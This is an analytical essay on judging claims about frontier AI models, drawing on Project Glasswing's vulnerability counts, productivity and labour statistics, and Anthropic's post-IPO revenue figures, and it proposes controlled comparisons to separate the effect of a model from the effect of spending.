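Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) and published on 22 May, states that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a little over a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than it would expect from human testers. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

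Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits "Claude Mythos Preview and other AI models", so the increase is not a comparison of one model with another. *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers*, from the security blog flyingpenguin, also disputes the count. It points out that several of the most worrying kinds of flaw, such as escapes from the browser's sandbox, were credited to human reporters.

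Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It published what happened at each stage, which makes these figures easier to assess than the partners' totals:

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that security firms or Anthropic had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
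| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers, by the best rating available | 530 |
| Of these, flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Nine out of ten reports that reviewers checked described real flaws, which is a good rate, but more than a third of those the model rated as serious were minor or not real. From these rates, Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws among the 6,202 reports. The projection assumes that the reports reviewers had not yet checked were as accurate as the ones they had. If reviewers began with the most promising reports, the true number would be lower.

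Epoch AI used public records instead of partners' statements. It counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had entered in the standard international register. The total was 2.42 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.62 times in May. Epoch AI expected further growth because organisations often register a flaw some time after finding it. May's total gives some support to a prediction of a fourfold rise over a full year, but it could also reflect a temporary burst as organisations worked through old code.

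In the Schneier on Security post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, which is how such numbers are usually interpreted. He also objects that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its data.

The clearest example supporting his view is curl, a data-transfer tool used in an enormous number of products. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Of Mythos Preview's five reports, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had.

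This is good evidence that earlier AI tools could clean up a codebase thoroughly, but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview is no better at searching, because even a perfect searcher would find little in code with few flaws left. The old flaws found in OpenBSD and FFmpeg could overstate its advantage over earlier tools, since those projects may not have had an equally thorough AI search before.

Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that earlier models were too. It thought the new model's advantage was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. Building an exploit helps with both, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. These improvements could save security teams a lot of work even if the model found no flaw that Opus 4.6 would have missed.

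### Separating the model from the money

It is hard to tell how much of the jump in reported flaws came from Mythos Preview, because the $100 million in credits gave the partners a much larger search budget at the same time as they got a better model. An older model with the same budget might have produced much of the jump.

Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000, which turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. At that price, $100 million in credits would pay for 5,000 such searches, or about 100 for each of 50 partners. The partners may not have used all the credits, but OpenAI's Daybreak programme was funding similar work. Free credits also make it worthwhile to look for flaws that a company would not pay to find.

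The 3.6-fold increase in flaws found in May is weak evidence that the model improved, because higher spending could also explain it. If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to spending, spending would have to rise 3.6-fold. If it rises only with the square root of spending, because the easy flaws are found first, spending would have to rise 13-fold. Either is possible for a company that had a small AI budget for security. Partners also assigned more staff and brought in outside firms, which would raise the count with any model.

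Anthropic's crash test comes closest to holding effort constant, because each model got one run at each entry point. Mythos Preview caused two to four times as many basic crashes as Opus 4.6, but cost about five times as much per token. Unless Mythos Preview used fewer tokens per run, Opus caused more basic crashes per dollar. But running Opus five times would not have produced five times as many different crashes, and Mythos Preview clearly caused more of the severe ones.

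A fairer comparison would give several models the same budget to search the same software. It could use 30 projects, half of which AI tools had already searched thoroughly, as they had curl, and half of which they had not. The organisers would freeze a copy of each project so that bugs found by one model were not fixed before the next model searched. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 would each search every copy twice, once with $2,000 of tokens at public prices and once with $20,000.

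Reviewers who did not know which model had written a report would decide whether the reported flaw was real, how serious it was and whether another report described the same flaw. Each model would get the same number of reviewer hours per project, so a model with fewer false alarms would get more real flaws through the review. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. The main outcome would be the number of different serious flaws the reviewers confirmed.

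Comparing models at the same budget would show the effect of the model, and comparing each model's results at its two budgets would show the effect of spending. If Opus 4.6 found nearly as much as Mythos Preview with $20,000, most of the Glasswing jump probably came from money and attention. If Mythos Preview found serious flaws with $2,000 that Opus missed with $20,000, spending more on Opus would be a poor substitute for using Mythos Preview.

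The searches would cost about $2 million (30 projects, three models and $22,000 per search), or 2% of the credits, plus the reviewers' pay. Anthropic could have run them during the restricted release with its existing partners. It would be cheaper to compare the 21 organisations with similar companies that had spent heavily on public models. But companies that get early access probably differ in other ways, so only the controlled search would give a convincing answer.

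### After the June release

Claude Fable 5, the Mythos-class model released to the public in June, had restricted cyber abilities. Anthropic reserved the other configuration, Claude Mythos 5, for approved users. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. On one set of complete attack exercises, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8, the best Opus model at the time.

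Epoch AI had predicted that if these abilities became widely available, successful attacks would increase greatly unless maintainers repaired flaws much faster. The June release did not properly test that prediction, because Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block dangerous requests. Even without a large increase in attacks that summer, the April warnings might not have been exaggerated, because the safeguards could have worked or attackers could have needed more time.

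Later evidence on repairs is more informative. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. Garrity counted 26,153 findings in total, only 14% more than Anthropic had reported in May. Of these, 2,736 were in the ledger and 202 were fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers.

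He also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 91% of the findings it checked were real, since the ledger lists more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. That comparison is a little unfair, because a maintainer can reject a report much faster than repair a flaw, and 2,096 reports were still awaiting a fix. The severity ratings are a stronger reason for doubt. Of the flaws that both rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers know better than Claude whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in practice. They may also prefer lower ratings because higher ones mean urgent work, but a gap of 40 points is hard to explain that way.

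Someone else had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, so others were finding some of the same problems. This is what one would expect if Mythos Preview was partly finding sooner what people and older tools would have found anyway.

By May, Anthropic had identified human work as the new bottleneck. Security staff had to confirm each flaw, and maintainers, many of them volunteers, had to design a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. When it expanded the programme, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. Until that work speeds up, a model that finds twice as many flaws may not help users much, because the extra flaws would have to wait to be fixed.

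On 6 October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access. The programme gives approved security teams several models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. That should help defenders, but it makes later counts of flaws harder to interpret. Unless the teams record which model found each flaw and how much they spent, outsiders will not be able to tell what any one model contributed.

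## Waiting for labour, productivity and GDP data

The flaws that Glasswing partners found are at most evidence about one field. To judge claims about the whole economy, many economists would rather wait until the effects appear in employment, productivity or GDP data, even if that takes years.

The main reason to wait is that labour, productivity and GDP data measure the economic effects that a transformative model is supposed to have. Anyone judging from a benchmark score has to assume how much the model will raise output instead of measuring it. The figures are also hard to game. The technologies that have transformed the economy took decades to do it, so neither excitement nor disappointment in the first year was a good guide to their eventual effect.

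### Electric motors and computers

The usual historical comparison comes from Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. Economists in the 1980s were puzzled that companies kept buying computers while productivity hardly grew. The economist Robert Solow said that computers appeared everywhere except in the productivity statistics (as repeated by Buteau, a blogger). David (1989) replied that people in 1900 could have said the same of electric generators, which were then "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

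The first central power stations opened around 1881, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories (David 1990, *The Dynamo and the Computer*). It took about two more decades for their share to pass half.

Electricity was slow to raise productivity in large part because of how factories were built. At first, factory owners put one large electric motor where the steam engine had stood and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. They gained far more once each machine had its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But that often required a new factory, and an owner whose old one still made money had little reason to tear it down. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the marked acceleration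 in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, nearly 40 years after the first power stations.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path, because people, companies and institutions can only change so fast, however capable the models become. They argue that the rapid uptake of chatbots is consistent with this, since a technology can reach many people long before it does much of their work. In an August 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

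The analogy has limits. AI could spread faster than electric motors did, because a company can subscribe to a model in an afternoon and needs no new building. Where the work depends on private data and a company's own software, though, the company still has to rebuild some of its systems. The examples are also biased by hindsight, because we remember electricity's slow start only because it eventually succeeded, and forget the inventions that started slowly and then failed. A technology could still matter after a long delay, but the delay isn't evidence that it will.

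Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why measured productivity might fall at first. Suppose a firm with 100 employees moves ten of them from serving customers to redesigning its procedures around AI. Its sales fall by a tenth while its wage bill stays the same. Statisticians record a drop in productivity because they don't count the new procedures as output, even though the procedures are valuable. In later years the procedures raise sales without any recorded investment, so productivity looks better than it is. The economists estimated that counting the hidden investment that accompanied computers would put American productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017.

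The theory is plausible, but it makes the claim about AI harder to refute, because a supporter can interpret both rising and falling productivity as signs of success. To keep the claim testable, the supporter would have to give a date by which productivity should have started to rise.

### How large a gain has to be before anyone can see it

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what to look for:

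gain in productivity ≈ share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If bookkeeping made up 1% of GDP and became 20% cheaper, the economy could produce the same goods and services with 0.2% fewer resources. Multiplying an activity's share of GDP by its cost saving is a version of Hulten's theorem, which works best for small changes.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used it for a well-known pessimistic forecast. In an essay in Fortune (2024), he estimated that AI would meaningfully affect only 4.6% of tasks in the American economy within a decade, with an average saving of about 14%. That gives a total gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. In his academic paper he gave a lower figure, under 0.55%, because many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success for a model to learn from.

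Both of Acemoglu's inputs are open to dispute. The 14% came from experiments with models that are now several generations old, and the 4.6% depends on which tasks companies find worth automating. The formula also leaves out products that nobody could make before. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls a gain of 0.71 percentage points plausible and appears to mean 0.71 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. A gain of that size would require AI to affect about 28% of GDP within ten years, assuming a saving of 25%.

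In an intermediate case, AI affects 5% of GDP and saves a quarter of the cost. The total gain is 1.25% (5% × 25%), or 0.125 percentage points a year if it arrives evenly over ten years. In an economy the size of America's, the total gain is worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year by the tenth year.

An observer has to distinguish the gain from ordinary variation in the statistics, which is large. The most suitable public series is *Total Factor Productivity*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, a regional branch of the US central bank. It tracks total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital combined, and adjusts for how intensively companies use their workers and machines. In the year to June 2026, its annualised quarterly growth rates were 2.35%, 0.30%, −2.13% and −2.19%. Their standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points, more than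 17 times the gain we are looking for.

Averaging over n quarters divides the noise by only the square root of n. For a gain of g points a year to exceed twice the standard error, n has to be at least (2 × 2.2 / g)².

| Case | Total gain over ten years | Gain per year | Time until it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's forecast | 0.66% | 0.07 points | More than 1,000 years |
| 5% of GDP, 25% saving | 1.25% | 0.125 points | About 300 years |
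| 28% of GDP, 25% saving | 7.1% | 0.71 points | About 9 years |
| 40% of GDP, 50% saving | 20% | 2 points | A little over 1 year |

The gains last only ten years, so they would never be detected if detection takes 300. Four quarters are too few to estimate the noise well, but even halving it would only bring the 300 years down to about 75. The calculation also assumes that we know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI, which makes detection look easier than it is. A faster rollout wouldn't help much. If the whole 1.25% arrived within two years, it would add about 0.6 percentage points a year, which is less than one standard error over that period.

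GDP and productivity figures can therefore confirm or refute the largest claims fairly quickly. The 10% annual growth that Nadella named would be obvious without statistics. But a flat productivity figure provides almost no evidence about whether a technology is worth 1% of GDP, so people who cite one as proof that AI has no effect are reading too much into it.

### Productivity in 2026

US productivity growth has picked up since 2023. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (San Francisco Fed, 2026) reports that output per hour in the business sector grew by 2.5% a year from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026. The rate was 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% during the computer boom from 1996 to 2004. *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (Fleming, 2026) reports a rise of 2.9% over the year to the first quarter of 2026 for private nonfarm business, the sector in Brynjolfsson's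 bet with Gordon.

Output per hour is a poor measure of what AI contributes. It rises when companies buy more equipment for each worker, even if they use it no better than before, and companies have been spending heavily on data centres. It also rises when people work harder. For the last quarter of 2025, the Slovenian newspaper Delo compared a headline growth rate of 1.8% with 0.2% on the San Francisco measure, which removes these effects.

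The same thing happened in the year to June 2026. Output per hour grew by about 2% because companies had more equipment and used it more intensively. But TFP adjusted for utilisation, the residual that should contain better technology, fell by 0.42%. With noise of this size, the margin around the average is about 2 points either way. The figures rule out an enormous jump in efficiency during that year but are compatible with a modest one.

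A more sophisticated method has not given a clear answer. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth. Using data to the end of 2025, the model put the probability that a high-growth period had begun at 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on TFP. The two weak quarters since then would probably lower the TFP-based estimate.

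The researchers then tested their model on the last boom by cutting off the data at the end of 1997, when that boom was already under way. The probabilities were rising, and output per hour gave the more hopeful signal, much as it does now, but neither measure showed clearly that a boom had begun. The test was also easier than judging at the time would have been, because it used revised data that nobody had in 1997. Someone who waits for national productivity figures to settle the question should expect to learn of a boom several years after it starts.

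### Companies, young workers and programmers

More detailed data can show effects sooner, because researchers can compare groups within the economy instead of looking for a change in the total.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks companies whether they use AI. On one unchanged version of the question, the share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (August 2026). At that pace, half of all companies would be using AI in just under five years, much faster than factories took up electric motors, though the two are measured differently. The figure for motors is their share of mechanical power, which reflects how much work they did, while the Census figure counts a company where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its whole operation. A large economic effect requires adoption, and most companies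 don't yet use AI.

The most discussed study of jobs is by Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They use payroll records, which are more detailed than a household survey and show month by month whom companies employ in each occupation. Their August 2026 update found no widespread job losses, but among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than that of their peers.

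A gap that size would be hard to miss, and it fits the idea that models do the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn. But remote work could also explain it. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, so they are also the easiest to do from home. Experienced staff find it harder to train beginners at a distance, so companies that switched to remote work might have hired fewer beginners even without AI. In the 2025 version of the study, the gap remained when the economists left out occupations suited to remote work. This is evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation, but the exclusion also removed many of the occupations in which AI is most useful.

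Timing can also help separate the effect of AI from that of remote work, since remote work spread in 2020 and ChatGPT came out in late 2022. But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. A better test would compare occupations that are equally suited to remote work but differ in how much of the work AI can do. Even if AI explains the entire gap, the gap opened over more than three years and several generations of models, so nobody can use it to predict what the next model will do.

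In software, economists can measure AI's effect on both the work done and the finished product. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Taken at face value, the first two figures mean that each release now takes more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

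Part of the difference could be waste, and part could come from work that people still do at the old speed, such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and testing them. Some of the extra activity may also improve software in ways that releases and downloads don't capture. Still, the study suggests that measures taken early in the process can greatly overstate the final gain. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Based on Demirer, Musolff and Yang's results, the increase in finished, useful software is probably a small fraction of that.

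### Revenue, the fastest indicator

A developer's revenue appears within weeks and reflects what customers actually pay. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* therefore offers a rare prediction, based on an unreleased model, that we can compare with results. Wiblin thought releasing Mythos would likely push Anthropic's annualised revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars, though he gave no date.

Anthropic released Mythos-class models in June 2026 and published its accounts that autumn, when it sold shares to the public for the first time. American rules require the prospectus for such a sale to include audited annual accounts but allow quarterly accounts to be unaudited. Investors can sue a company that misstates either, so both are more reliable than the leaks and interviews people had to use before.

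*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47% after the June release. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is more up to date because it scales revenue from a recent period, often a month, to a full year. In this table, the figure for late May comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and the last two come from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

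| Date | Annualised revenue | Average growth per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | $9 billion | |
| End of March 2026 | $30 billion | 49%, or $7 billion |
| End of May 2026 | $47 billion | 25%, or $8.5 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | 11%, or $6 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | 14%, or $10 billion |

"Hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. Nearly five months after the release, Anthropic had about 40% of that. It will reach $200 billion in October 2027 if it keeps adding $10 billion a month, or around May 2027 if it keeps growing by 14% a month. Wiblin's forecast was much too high for the period soon after release. The amount could still prove right, but by then Anthropic will have released several more models, and nobody could credit the result to Mythos.

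The summer figures support his case slightly more than the table suggests. Third-quarter revenue of $17 billion corresponds to an average of $68 billion a year, while the run rate at the end of the quarter was $71 billion. Unless Anthropic calculates the two differently, the run rate must already have been around $65 billion early in the quarter, so most of the growth since May came within weeks of the June release. Growth also exceeded Anthropic's forecast. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that, around the start of June, the company was telling investors its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July. Companies tend to choose forecasts they can beat, but the new models may well have brought in billions of dollars that Anthropic hadn't expected.

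However, customers could not use the new models for much of that time. Head Topics' *Anthropic Launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 AI Models* reports that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using them, and that Anthropic withdrew both models days after the launch. The government lifted the controls weeks later. Wiblin was also writing about a model without Fable 5's cybersecurity restrictions, so this is an imperfect test of his prediction.

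OpenAI is a rough control group because it had no Mythos-class release in June, though it sold new models of its own. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, citing The Information, puts OpenAI's sales at $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third, a 49% increase that is close to Anthropic's 47%. OpenAI's figures are unconfirmed, and its new flagship reached customers only in the last month of the quarter. Still, if both companies grew at about the same pace, the most likely cause is something they shared, such as rising demand for coding agents, rather than a property of one model.

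Price cuts and limited computing power can also complicate the link between revenue and usefulness. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts cost it $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back raises third-quarter growth only from 47% to about 51%, so lower prices explain little of the slowdown. A shortage of computing power could explain more. The company paid a premium for capacity on short-term contracts, which suggests it didn't have enough. If it couldn't serve all its customers, its revenue would understate how much its models were worth to them.

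Five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). If one of them switched supplier, that could look like a change in the value of AI. The customer base did broaden, however. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 in September (Prothom Alo, *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*).

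Nearly half of the revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 there and the marketplace keeps $20, a company that reports gross revenue records $100 and one that reports net revenue records $80, so two developers' figures are comparable only if both use the same method. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules. Mint thinks these probably include rival laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers. Such sales, roughly $2 billion in nine months, show that competitors want the model, but not that other industries find it useful.

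The concern that Anthropic sells far below cost now looks weaker. Some subscriptions may still lose money, but the company as a whole made an operating profit in the second quarter, and in the third its operating expenses, including research, exceeded revenue by only about 3%.

Even these sums are small compared with the world economy. World output was $118 trillion last year, according to Mint, so a run rate of $81 billion is 0.07% of it, and $200 billion would be 0.17%. Revenue can differ widely from the total benefit, because a customer who pays $100 may gain $1,000 or nothing. But a company with sales below a thousandth of world output has not yet transformed the world economy, unless its customers gain many times what they pay. If they do, the gain should eventually appear in their accounts.

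### What waiting can miss

No official statistic isolates a single model. An office worker may use three models in a day, and the Census Bureau asks only about AI in general. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. By then, the company had already replaced the June version twice. A statistician measuring the effect of Fable 5 on annual output would have had a few months of data, from a period when hardly any company had reorganised its work.

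Supporters of waiting can answer that the individual model rarely matters. Successors usually do at least what their predecessors did, so effects build up over a series of models, and it is more useful to ask what the series has changed. On this view, the claim should be about a generation of models, much as the rewritten security claim was about "AI systems". That works for a historian but doesn't help a company that has to decide in June whether to buy the model on offer. The company would learn more from a short uplift trial with its own staff.

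An outside event sometimes lets economists separate one model's effects from those of other models. When the Commerce Department's controls ended, customers regained access to Fable 5 on a date the government had chosen for its own reasons. Economists could count finished software releases or resolved customer complaints in the weeks before and after that date, and compare companies that relied on Claude with similar companies that used other suppliers. The result would cover only short-term effects at companies that were already heavy users, but it would be far better evidence about one model than any national average.

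A more serious objection is that harm may come before the data. If a model lets criminals break into hospital computers, statistics on break-ins will confirm it only after patients have suffered. The evidence required therefore has to depend on the consequences of the decision. Suppose a hospital group can bring forward its software repairs for $1 million, and a successful attack would cost it $50 million. If the repairs would prevent the attack, bringing them forward is worthwhile once the chance of an attack exceeds 2%. Evidence from a restricted release can justify such an estimate long before anyone has counted attacks. The same evidence would be far too weak to justify a government retraining a million workers, because that policy is expensive, hard to reverse and would lose little from a year's delay.

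Waiting also fails when the effects are large but don't pass through the market. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, out of roughly 160 million workers in the United States. If an unreleased model doubled what each of them achieved, the gain would not show up in any productivity series. The relevant measure in that case is the pace of progress inside the company, which METR estimated from internal data.

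GDP can even move first for reasons unrelated to whether the models work. Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and other developers are spending on a similar scale. Data centre construction counts as output in the year it takes place, even if nobody ever uses the data centres. Someone who has waited for GDP data should therefore look at what AI's customers produce and exclude what its suppliers build.
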